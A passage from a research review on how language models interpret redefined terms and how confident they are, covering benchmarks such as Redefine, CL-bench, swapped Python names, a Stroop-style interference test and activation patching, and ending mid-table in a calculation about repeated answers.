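A further procedure extended self-grading to a wide range of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write and answer five related questions, then grade its answers in a fresh query. It also had to write some slightly wrong answers, so that a model that approved everything would not look consistent. About 31% of verdicts were inconsistent, and doubling this gave the reported rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and if it approves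 a wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake. This argument supports a lower bound of 31% rather than 62%, and only if every mistake the procedure detects is a misunderstanding.

One of their own examples shows why that is doubtful. A Claude model correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. But it graded this answer as wrong. It may have applied a wrong idea of "third cousin" when grading, or it may have had the right idea and miscounted the generations.

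### Judging whether a definition is correct

A researcher can ask models to judge definitions instead of producing them. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) did this with 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. They made 2,678 of the false versions by removing a qualifying phrase and the other 1,940 by replacing key words with related ones. They tested five models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

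Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions. The other models accepted between 16.3% and 37.8%, and often invented a fault in the ones they rejected. They rejected between 89.6% and 96.2% of the false definitions, while Opus rejected only 63.0%, but a model that rejected everything would score 100% on these. The average of each model's two scores is a fairer measure. It ranges from 56% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning to 69% for Opus, and guessing would give 50%. The prompt may have contributed to the rejections, because its published template has a slot for the definition but none for the term, and a definition is hard to endorse without its term.

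The mistakes most relevant to newly defined terms involved missing phrases. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. The false version stopped at "until a failure occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted this version, but its explanation described the failure of the primary element. It had filled in the missing phrase from its own knowledge without saying so. Opus did the same with a definition of "demand paging", a way of moving data into a computer's main memory.

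Here the restored phrases were correct, but the same habit would cause a misreading of a contract whose drafter had deliberately left out a usual qualifier. Asking for a restatement could then be useful, because a checker could compare it with the source definition and find the words that were wrongly added. Errors in a restatement are good evidence of a misreading, though getting it right does little to show that the model understood the definition.

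Ejaz and colleagues did not give the models the standard's definitions, so the models' scores reflect knowledge of familiar terms. A test of learning from a text needs material the model could not already know.

### Definitions that are new to the model

WinoDict, an early attempt, is a set of pronoun puzzles with invented words. In one puzzle, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they plested violence", and the prompt explains that to plest is to be scared of something. The model must decide who "they" are. On the easier of two sets of puzzles, Google's large model PaLM-540B scored 78.6% after seeing five worked examples, compared with 95.6% when the puzzles contained the original words. Human volunteers scored 91.7% with the invented words. Without any definition, PaLM scored 52%, close to guessing, so its success depended on the definition.

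Eisenschlos and colleagues also replaced the definition with a one-word synonym, which raised PaLM's score to 88.4%. Much of the difficulty evidently came from working from a description instead of swapping one word for another. The researchers point out that the test has a weakness because its definitions belonged to existing English words. A model could work out that "plest" meant "fear" and solve the original puzzle. WinoDict is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

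That shortcut is much less useful in CL-bench, Dou and colleagues' February 2026 set of tasks based on unfamiliar material. Experts spent about 20 hours on each body of material and its tasks. They invented some of the material, took some from specialist or very recent sources, and altered some existing material, for instance by changing scientific and mathematical definitions. Of these methods, changing definitions is the closest to redefining a common word. When the researchers withheld the material, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% must have depended almost entirely on what it had read.

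The reasons models failed the rest are less clear. The inputs averaged about 10,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models succeeded less often on longer ones. Dou and colleagues describe a task in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery using a software manual. A user asked it to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. The model correctly refused, but its alternative plan omitted the airspace request that the manual required, as well as the drone and destination the user had named. It failed to use instructions it had been given, but nothing in this example suggests that it misunderstood a term.

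The researchers' division of failures into ignored and misused material also does not show whether a model misunderstood a rule. An answer counts as misusing the material whether the model misunderstood the rule or understood it but applied it incorrectly. Reading the model's reasoning might help distinguish these cases, but the grader evaluates only the final solution, according to the project's page, Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench family*.

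*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the failures. GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76.0% of the individual criteria. It failed 281 tasks by missing exactly one criterion. In three quarters of those 281 failures, the model broke a local rule about what a valid answer must contain or how to produce it, while such rules made up 55% of all the criteria. For example, one body of material required a log to include a particular warning whenever an event number was missing. A model could notice the missing number, report it clearly and still fail for leaving out the warning.

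The model could find these rules when asked. Zhong and colleagues had it list the requirements in the material before answering, without seeing the grading criteria, and its lists covered 94.4% of the rules that graders would use to judge the answer. They then had it answer, check the draft against the list and repair it, which raised the share of tasks solved to 28.1%. Lists from other tasks lowered performance below the starting point, and general criticism that used the same amount of computation did not improve it. The gain therefore came from having the relevant rules written out. It was small, though, considering how complete the lists were, so the model again did not always follow rules it could state.

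Zhong and colleagues described their 28.1% result, from July 2026, as the best to that point. Newer models have since overtaken the one that produced it, so it does not measure what the strongest models can do now. A companion test, CL-bench Life, replaces manuals and rulebooks with group chats, personal notes and activity records. According to Machine Heart's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, leading models solved about 14% to 22% of its 405 tasks and failed mainly by misusing the material.

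### Telling a misreading from a slip

A misreading occurs when a model takes a term in the wrong sense, while a slip is a mistake in carrying out a task the model has understood. Rereading the definition may correct a misreading, but after a slip such as losing count halfway through a calculation, the model needs to redo the calculation or use a program.

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules) by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. In many of the 115 tasks, the prompt defines an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes its state according to fixed rules, and the model has to apply those rules to a given string. For example, one machine recognises palindromes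 with an even number of letters, and the model must report how many steps the machine takes on "abba", where it stops and how many marks it makes. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3, answered 27.8% of the tasks entirely correctly.

To find out why models failed, Dong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 rate wrong answers from 1 to 5 on how well they interpreted the terminology and applied the machine's rules. Seven models scored 3.65 to 4.38 on terminology and 2.96 to 3.98 on rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models understand the formal definitions but fail in execution.

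The ratings alone are weak evidence for this. A low score for applying the rules could come from misreading a rule as easily as from losing track of the machine's state. The two scores were far apart for GPT-4o (4.09 and 3.21) but close for Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.65 and 3.49). The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, also answered only 12.5% of the same tasks correctly.

Other results from the study make a better case. Accuracy fell sharply as the input strings grew longer. A misread rule should cause errors on short strings too, as soon as the rule comes into play, whereas the chance of a slip grows with every step. (Longer strings may also bring more rules into play, so a careful comparison would use strings that need the same rules.)

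Repeated sampling also helps to separate misunderstandings from slips. Dong and colleagues sampled 32 answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 for each task. At least one was right in 39.1% of tasks, about three times the model's single-attempt accuracy. Luck aside, the model must have been able to interpret the rules correctly in those tasks, and many of its failures there were probably slips. Taking the most common of the 32 answers raised accuracy only to 17.4%. That method removes random slips but keeps stable errors, including those from settling on a wrong meaning. The 61% of tasks with no right answer remain ambiguous, because a task can be so long that every attempt contains a slip.

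The strongest evidence comes from the wrong answers. The tester can work out in advance the answer each likely misreading would produce. A wrong answer that matches one of these predictions then points to that misreading, while one that matches none looks more like a slip.

### A set of questions for one definition

Suppose a warehouse manual redefines a common word: "An item is damaged if its packaging is torn or has lost its original seal, whatever the condition of the goods." A model could misread this definition in at least three ways. It could keep the ordinary meaning and count an item as damaged if the goods are broken. It could merge the two meanings and count an item as damaged if either the packaging or the goods have a fault. Or it could apply only the first half of the definition and check only for torn packaging.

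The first question is what "damaged" means in the manual. A model could answer it correctly by copying the manual's definition and still apply any of the three misreadings.

The next question is a clear case in which a box is torn and the vase inside is broken. The item counts as damaged under the correct reading of the definition and under all the misreadings, so the question is worth asking only because a wrong answer would suggest a basic failure, such as not finding the definition.

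For a borderline case, suppose a customs officer removed the original seal from a box, inspected the vase inside and closed the box with new tape. The vase is fine and the cardboard isn't torn. The item counts as damaged under the definition because the packaging has lost its original seal, though many people would hesitate to call it damaged.

In the fourth question, the ordinary meaning of "damaged" and the manual's definition give opposite answers. A box is untorn and still has its original seal, but the vase inside is in pieces. Under the manual's definition, the item is not damaged.

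A fifth question tests execution by asking how many items on a list of 40 are damaged. Ten have lost their seal but contain sound goods, five are torn but contain sound goods, five are torn and contain broken goods, ten have intact packaging but contain broken goods, and ten have no fault.

| Question | Manual's definition | Ordinary meaning | Either meaning | Torn packaging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
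| Torn box, broken vase | damaged | damaged | damaged | damaged |
| New tape, sound vase | damaged | not damaged | damaged | not damaged |
| Intact box, broken vase | not damaged | damaged | damaged | not damaged |
| Number damaged on the list | 20 | 15 | 30 | 10 |

The borderline case and the intact box with the broken vase give a different pair of answers for each of the four readings, so they form a keystone set in the sense of Mancoridis and colleagues if the model holds one of these four. A tester needs both questions, because a model that merges the two meanings can still get the borderline case right, and one that looks only for tears can still get the broken vase right. A model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time, so a tester should write several versions of each. With three versions of each, the chance of guessing all six correctly is 1 in 64.

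The list helps to separate slips from misreadings. If a model answers the single cases correctly but counts 19 or 21 damaged items, it has probably made a slip. If it counts 15, it may well have gone back to the ordinary meaning in the longer task.

*SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to identify the sentences that supported their answers and found that models can reach a correct answer without following the document properly. A tester could similarly ask a model which words of the definition decide each case. For the box with new tape, the model should cite the loss of the original seal. If it instead cites the chance that the officer harmed the vase, it has reached the right answer through the term's ordinary meaning.

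A test could replace "damaged" with an invented word such as "brelled" and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. The invented word has no ordinary meaning for the model to confuse with the defined one, so any difference in scores between the two versions would measure how much the ordinary meaning of "damaged" interferes.

Some cases have more than one defensible answer. If an outer carton is torn but the box inside is untouched, the manual does not specify which of them is the packaging. A test of understanding should leave this case out, but it would be useful in a test of confidence, because a model that understood the definition should be less confident here than about the customs officer's tape.

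## Why the ordinary meaning of a word intrudes on its new one

Since 2022, researchers have measured how much ordinary meanings interfere with new ones by redefining numbers, program commands and everyday words. Most of their results concern how well models grasped the new meanings. Some also show how strongly a model preferred its answer, which is one measure of confidence, but none of these researchers asked the models how sure they were.

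### The Redefine task

In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Larger models usually do better, so an exception might expose something that more training harms. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, including Redefine, by Xudong Shen. In a typical Redefine item, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and the model must choose between 4 and 3.

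The task has 1,244 items. Paid workers who checked a sample of at least 50 agreed with Shen's answers every time. The models did much worse. In every series the organisers tested, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model scored at or below chance.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the training text, in which π begins with a 3, and the prompt, in which it begins with a 4. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in training. The same explanation fits another winning task, which asked for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplied the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder".

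Small models may have had an unfair advantage on Redefine, though, because the prompt contains the correct digit, 4, but not the tempting wrong one, 3. A small model that tends to repeat what it has just read would pick 4 without having understood the redefinition. Part of the decline may therefore come from larger models repeating the prompt less often.

The downward trend also predicted later models' performance poorly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that when Google's PaLM-540B was included, performance still fell steadily as models grew on only four of the 11 tasks. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend on those four flat or U-shaped (falling, then rising). The paper suggests that medium-sized models are just capable enough to carry out the tempting wrong task, whereas large ones can ignore it.

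### Swapped names in Python

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model that falls back on an old meaning is hesitant or sure of itself. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, measured this for redefined commands in the programming language Python. In Python, `print` displays a value and `len` gives the length of something. The line

`len, print = print, len`

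swaps the two names. After it, `print` gives a length and `len` displays a value. To display the length of x, a programmer would normally write `print(len(x))` but must now write `len(print(x))`.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub. Before each function, they added a line that swapped the names of two commands the function used. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version, in which the two names were exchanged to match. Every model gave the wrong version the higher probability every time.

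To measure how strongly a model preferred the wrong version, they calculated its average loss,

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct version when only the two versions count. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. If the model puts 99% on the wrong version, the loss is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. In OpenAI's GPT-3 series, each larger model had a higher loss than the one before it, so the models became more confident in the wrong code as they grew. Meta's OPT series showed much the same pattern. Among models trained specifically on code, one series was roughly flat and another had only two sizes to compare.

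Miceli-Barone and colleagues could not get these probabilities from the chat models of early 2023, so they showed the models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so the models were following the ordinary meanings rather than guessing.

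This is the clearest evidence in the early studies that confidence can rise along with misreading, but it has two limitations. First, the models in the probability test never got an item right, so an AUROC cannot be calculated. Second, the probability a model gives a piece of code is not quite the probability that the code works. People hardly ever write `len(print(x))`, so a model trained to predict what people write may give it a low probability even when the prompt states the swap. This explanation fits the chat models' failure less well, because they were asked directly which version was correct.

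### Redefined constants and units

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) expanded Redefine into a more systematic experiment on 19 models. They redefined 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and 16 units, such as the minute. Each constant received three increasingly strange values, so π became 4.5, then 500, then −10. In two further versions, the prompt told the model to treat one constant as another. The milder version replaced π with the golden ratio, about 1.6, and the harsher one replaced it with Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup>.

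The questions had three levels of difficulty. The easiest usually asked for the first digit of the constant, the next required a short calculation such as multiplying π by 3, and the hardest required several steps, such as finding the Earth's surface area. The researchers asked each question once without redefining the constant. After the redefinition, they called a response "anchored" if it gave the answer that would have been correct under the original definition, which is good evidence of a misreading.

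Under the harsher swap, the results for Meta's three Llama models depend heavily on the question. Each accuracy or anchoring percentage is based on 15 questions, so a single answer accounts for about 7%.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions right with no redefinition | 53% | 80% | 73% |
| Anchored, short calculations | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| Anchored, hard questions | 20% | 33% | 53% |
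| Anchored, hard questions with answer options | 20% | 73% | 93% |

The first three rows are for answers in the model's own words. Anchoring rose steeply with model size on the hard questions but fell with size on the short calculations. On the hard questions, it was worst when the ordinary answer appeared among the options.

One reason for the difference is that a model must be able to solve a hard problem to give its ordinary answer. Across all the models, better performance on the hard questions before the harsher swap went with more anchoring after it, with a correlation of 0.67 for free answers and 0.75 when the models were given options. But this cannot explain the gap between the two larger Llamas, which solved about the same number of problems before the swap.

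The wording of the questions may explain more, since most of the hard ones never mention the redefined constant. If a model is given a new definition of π and then asked for the Earth's surface area, "about 510 million square kilometres" is a defensible answer because the planet is still the same size. Similarly, a square with sides of 5 has the same diagonal whatever number the symbol √2 stands for. The short calculations are a fairer test because they are about the constant itself, and the largest Llama did best on them. The abstract's statement that performance "degrades with scale" is therefore too broad. Stringli and colleagues themselves note that larger models also gave more correct answers after redefinitions.

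Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce anchoring. Worked examples did better and gave the lowest anchoring for about half of the models. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt averaged 16 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet anchored only slightly less with extended thinking on. Redefined units caused less anchoring than redefined constants, perhaps because the models' training data contains fewer calculations that use the conversion values.

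### Refusals as a measure of confidence

Stringli and colleagues also conclude that "false confidence" rises with scale. They infer this from the share of refusals to carry out the redefinition among responses that were neither correct nor anchored. They did not ask the models for confidence ratings or record probabilities. The share was 56% for Llama 8B, 39% for Llama 70B and 1% for Llama 405B. The researchers interpret the decline as a growing willingness to answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

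But a model that refuses to treat π as −10 may be objecting to the premise without doubting its answer. A larger model may comply more often because it recognises a hypothetical question. In the study, Llama 8B's refusals fell from 56% to 2% when the prompt included a few worked examples with redefinitions, which suggests that many of them had depended on whether the model accepted the exercise. Larger models also did not always refuse less. When answering in their own words, Mistral 7B refused in 7% of responses and the much larger Mistral Large in 16%. These figures show how models respond to an odd request, but provide little evidence of how confident the models were in their interpretation of it.

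### A Stroop-style test

Counting wrong answers can also miss interference that is too weak to change the answer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures this interference by adapting a 1935 experiment by the psychologist John Ridley Stroop, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. In Stroop's task, the required answer stays the same while the researcher varies whether the word suggests a competing answer.

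In one of Wang's items, the prompt says that a document's glossary defines "doctor" as "forest". It then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The answer that follows the definition, called the target, is "forest". The answer that the ordinary meaning suggests, called the distractor, is "hospital". Wang scores the model's preference as

S = log P(target) − log P(distractor).

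A positive score means that the model gives "forest" the higher probability. The control prompt is identical except that it defines a bland word, such as "class", as "forest" and then asks about "class". The target and distractor are still "forest" and "hospital", but "class" has no particular connection with hospitals. The interference is the difference between the two scores:

interference = S(control) − S(redefined familiar word).

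Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, scored 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", a difference of 8.75. (Wang reports 8.61, which uses the average of six bland words.) The scores are natural logarithms, so the model gave "forest", the right answer, about 19 million times the probability of "hospital" in the first case and about 3,000 times in the second. The familiar word cut the odds by a factor of more than 6,000, but the right answer was still far more likely.

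A user could not have detected this from the model's answer, and probably not from its confidence either. If "forest" and "hospital" were the only possible answers, the probability of "forest" would be above 99.9% in both cases. Interference this small does not amount to a misreading, but it is a weakness that might matter in a longer or more confusing prompt.

### How strong the interference is

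Wang tested 176 such items, each in four wordings, on 11 openly available models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference across the models ranged from 1.31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, which cuts the odds in favour of the target by a factor of about 4, to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, which cuts them by a factor of about 15. Around a fifth of the individual items showed no interference or the reverse effect.

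The size of the effect depended on the kind of redefinition.

| Redefinition | Example | Average interference | Odds cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | "small" means big | 1.16 | 3 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means process | 2.54 | 13 |
| Other sense or namesake | "jaguar" means car | 2.66 | 14 |
| Unrelated meaning | "apple" means river | 3.97 | 53 |

The technical meanings are the most similar to those in real documents, but the models had probably seen many of them in training, since programmers commonly use "thread" and "port" in these senses. Training does not help in the same way with a contract's private definition of "Trademarks". The low figure for opposites may be partly due to the wording, because those items asked for a synonym of the word, while the others asked for a related word.

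After adjusting for other differences between items and models, Wang found less interference in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Early results on Redefine showed the opposite pattern. Wang's trend is encouraging, but all 11 models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so it does not show how much interference remains in those.

If the ordinary meaning causes the interference, a stronger association should cause more of it. Wang tested this by asking the model for a word related to "doctor", without giving a definition, and measuring how much it preferred "hospital" to "forest". Each extra unit of this preference was associated with about 0.11 more units of interference, measured on the same logarithmic scale. The relationship held for new meanings that were technical, unrelated or alternative, but was too weak to distinguish from zero for opposites.

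That figure also gives a rough idea of how much of a model's old preference the definition overrides. If the model simply added its old preference to the effect of the definition, each extra unit of old preference would produce a full unit of interference. The measured increase was only about a tenth of that (a fifth for unrelated meanings), so the definition seems to override most of the old preference, but not all of it.

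Wang suggests that this residue of the ordinary meaning is what one would expect from a system that treats a definition as uncertain evidence. It is sensible to weigh a surprising claim about the world against earlier knowledge, because the claim may be wrong. But a drafter who writes that "Trademarks" means the marks in Exhibit A is setting the word's meaning for that contract, so the reader's earlier idea of trademarks should have no bearing on what the clause covers. Wang's experiments do not show that models weigh evidence in this way.

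### Undoing the interference inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each stage. Researchers can copy activations from one run into another to see which ones affect the answer. This method is called activation patching.

Wang ran a control prompt, saved its activations and copied some of them into the run with the redefined familiar word. The experiment used five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and only redefinitions to an opposite, such as "small" means big. There were three places to patch: "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the later question. Wang measured the result as

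recovery = (S(patched) − S(redefined)) / (S(control) − S(redefined)),

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it removed all the interference.

Patching all three places gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, depending on the model. Patching only the two places where "small" appears gave 0.59 to 0.89. Some recovery is expected from those two, since patching them is close to replacing "small" with the bland word. The extra gain from patching "big", the third place, is more informative because that word is the same in both prompts. It suggests that "small" had also affected how the model processed the new meaning.

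In a further test, Wang kept the two patches for "small" but took the activation for "big" from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average became negative in every model. The old associate still became less likely, but support for the new meaning fell much more. Wang concludes that suppressing the ordinary meaning is not enough if the model loses the new one. The test does not fully establish this, because the other item usually involved a different target word, and patching in its activation would probably make the original target less likely.

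These results also don't explain why interference generally increased with the strength of the old association. Wang patched only cases where a word was redefined to mean its opposite, the one group that did not show this pattern.

### One later sentence can reverse a definition

In a real document, many sentences may separate a definition from the clause that depends on it, and some may use the word loosely. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested the effect of one such sentence on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 common words.

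In one example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as if it were the word "mouse", then asks it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. Across the word pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the newly assigned word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%, so the model evidently followed the instruction.

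The researchers then placed one sentence between the redefinition and the question, without saying that it had anything to do with either.

| Redefinition | Sentence that follows | Effect on the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
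| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

The sentences made little difference without a redefinition, so the reversals came from combining the sentences with a redefinition. Four other wordings of the instruction produced the same pattern on a smaller set of 56 pairs.

Not all of these reversals are misreadings. People can still call a mouse a "mouse" after "letter" is defined as mouse, so in the second row the model could return to "mouse" and still understand "letter" correctly. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their task measures which word the model writes, and that this is only indirect evidence of how it interprets the word. Some redefinitions are also very strange, such as "run" for "cold", because the task combines every word with every other.

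The last row most resembles a badly drafted contract that gives a word a special definition and then uses it in the ordinary sense in a later clause. In that row, the sentence weakened the redefinition without reversing it. A human reader might reasonably give the definition less weight too, since the later clause is some evidence that the drafter forgot it or meant it to apply more narrowly. A good reader would also become less sure of their interpretation. The experiment recorded the probabilities of two words, not the model's confidence in its interpretation, so it cannot show whether the model detected a conflict.

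### Semantic override and assumption injection

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested larger commercial models on problems from digital logic, the theory behind computer circuits. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. They call an answer a "semantic override" when it follows the ordinary meaning of a symbol or component despite a new definition in the prompt.

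In one problem, A and B are each either true or false, A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". Writing two letters together, as in AB, normally means "A and B". The prompt redefines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. Under the new definition, this becomes

(A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1,

which is always true, because either A or A′ must be. Under the ordinary meaning, the expression simplifies to B. Claude used the new definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B. Like the broken vase in the intact box, this problem separates the two readings clearly, and the wrong answer is easy to reach by perfectly valid algebra.

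The benchmark has only 30 problems, however, and the reported accuracies imply that just seven tested redefinitions. Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% on these (six out of seven), and Gemini scored 71.4% (five out of seven). A single different answer would have changed any of these scores by 14 points. Thota and colleagues say that redefinition was the hardest category for all three models, but ChatGPT scored slightly lower in another category, and for Claude and Gemini redefinition only tied for hardest. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. Gemini's overall accuracy of 80% implies six mistakes, but the detailed list of failures includes eight.

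Thota and colleagues repeatedly describe the wrong answers as "confident", but they report no confidence scores, so the description seems to rest on the answers' fluent and unqualified wording. They also argue that checking whether repeated answers agree would miss these errors, because the model may make the same one each time. This is plausible, and it is the problem of stable errors again, but they recorded only one answer per question, so they did not test it.

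Some of the other problems leave out information that the answer depends on. One concerns a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit. The problem sets the flip-flop's reset input to 1 but does not specify whether 1 or 0 triggers a reset. All three models assumed that 1 does and gave a definite answer. Thota and colleagues call this "assumption injection" and mark an answer correct only if it states the assumption or points out what is missing. Most engineers would probably make the same guess, but one might expect them to mention it.

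In its one listed semantic override, Claude rejected the prompt's definition of a NAND gate and used the standard one. A NAND gate normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, but the prompt defined it as a gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The benchmark counts this as the same kind of failure as answering B to the algebra problem, which ChatGPT and Gemini solved as if the prompt had redefined nothing. But someone reading Claude's answer would learn that the definition conflicted with ordinary usage and could tell the model which one to follow.

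## What confidence reveals when a definition is missing or supplied

None of the redefinition experiments asked the models how sure they were, but Wu and Xiao, who supplied the trademark example, did so in a November 2026 study. They asked models the same questions with and without the relevant definition, then checked whether confidence was lower on the wrong answers. This is the most direct evidence so far, but most of it concerns confidence when the definition was missing rather than when a model had read it and misunderstood it.

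### The questions and the models

Every question had four options. The best-controlled set used made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, Wu and Xiao decided whether each term would be a redefined common word, an invented word or a word in its ordinary meaning. The other three sets came from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts; the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities; and the documentation of a decentralised exchange, a system for trading cryptocurrencies without a central broker. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange questions as exploratory because the sources often allow more than one defensible answer.

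The main models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash. Of these, only DeepSeek V4 Flash has results for stated confidence and repeated answers, and only on the synthetic questions.

Wu and Xiao first reran the 1,244 Redefine items to check that the models could follow a definition. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%, where guessing between the two answers would give about 50%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, the two GPT models chose the ordinary answer about 98% of the time, so they had not simply favoured the odd-looking option. The strongest models can therefore follow a short, explicit redefinition, which models struggled to do in the original contest.

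Small models still have trouble with redefined terms. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories after swapping the categories' definitions, so that "rally", for example, might be defined as a march. Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions on only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept to the original categories on 21% to 56%. Like the Redefine rerun, this experiment measures whether models apply a definition, not how confident they are.

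### Errors without the definition

When Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions, both models they tested on the synthetic questions made the most errors on redefined common words.

| Kind of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash wrong | GPT-6-astra wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common word | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its ordinary meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

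Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so the models evidently inferred a good deal about the invented words from the question and its options. A redefined word can come with similar clues, but its ordinary meaning competes with them.

The figures in the table come from the 456 questions that Wu and Xiao also gave to a small model for comparison. The full synthetic set has 761 questions, and the extra ones are all about redefined words. DeepSeek's error rate was somewhat lower on those, which brings its overall rate on redefined words down to 36% but doesn't change the ordering.

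### Confidence without the definition

Wu and Xiao tested two main warning signs on DeepSeek V4 Flash: disagreement among ten answers to the same question, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Kind of word | Disagreement among ten answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 456 questions | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| Redefined common word | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented word | 0.641 | 0.715 |
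| Word in its ordinary meaning | 0.603 | 0.644 |

On invented words, DeepSeek's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as students' ratings of their answers on music and physics did (roughly 0.7). On redefined words, it did not reliably distinguish them. The value of 0.463 suggests slightly more confidence in wrong answers, but the 95% interval runs from 0.376 to 0.554, so the true value could easily be 0.5, which is chance. The difference between the two kinds of word is more certain, since the interval for invented words starts at 0.637. This difference fits the suggestion by Glenberg and colleagues that readers assume they understand until something unfamiliar alerts them.

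Familiarity may also explain why the signal fails on redefined words. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence on factual questions with how famous the subject was and with whether the model had known the fact. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more with fame (0.31) than with knowledge (0.21). If confidence in a word's meaning works similarly, a redefined common word will produce high confidence whether or not the ordinary meaning gives the right answer.

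An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that DeepSeek was bad at judging itself, though. The reporting clause in the trademark contract, for instance, fits a narrow definition and a broad one equally well. A perfectly self-aware reader would be unsure in both cases and could not rank one answer above the other. The level of confidence would distinguish that reader from a careless one, but Wu and Xiao do not report DeepSeek's average confidence, so their results address discrimination but not calibration.

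Glenberg and Epstein used students' course records to check whether an outsider could predict the students' errors as well as the students could. A similar check is possible here using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that answered the same questions. Qwen's uncertainty about its own answers scored 0.689 overall at ranking DeepSeek's errors, compared with 0.617 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. The intervals overlap, so Qwen was not clearly better, but there is no sign that DeepSeek's confidence reflects private knowledge of its own mistakes. Qwen did badly on redefined words too, at 0.537.

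### Why repeating the question misses stable errors

In the repeated-answer test, DeepSeek first answered all 761 synthetic questions with randomness off and got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with randomness on. For 93 of the 229 errors (41%), all ten repeats gave the same wrong answer. This share was 44% for redefined words, 30% for invented words and 33% for words in their ordinary meaning.

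A short calculation shows why a misreading tends to survive this treatment. Suppose that a model takes a word in its ordinary sense with probability p each time, and that this always leads to the same wrong option. If the answers are independent, all ten are wrong with probability p<sup>10</sup>. At least six of the ten are wrong, which is enough to win any vote, with probability

Σ<sub>k=6</sub><sup>10</sup> C(10, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>10−k</sup>,

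where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten answers.

| Chance of the misreading each time | All ten repeat it | At least six of ten repeat it |
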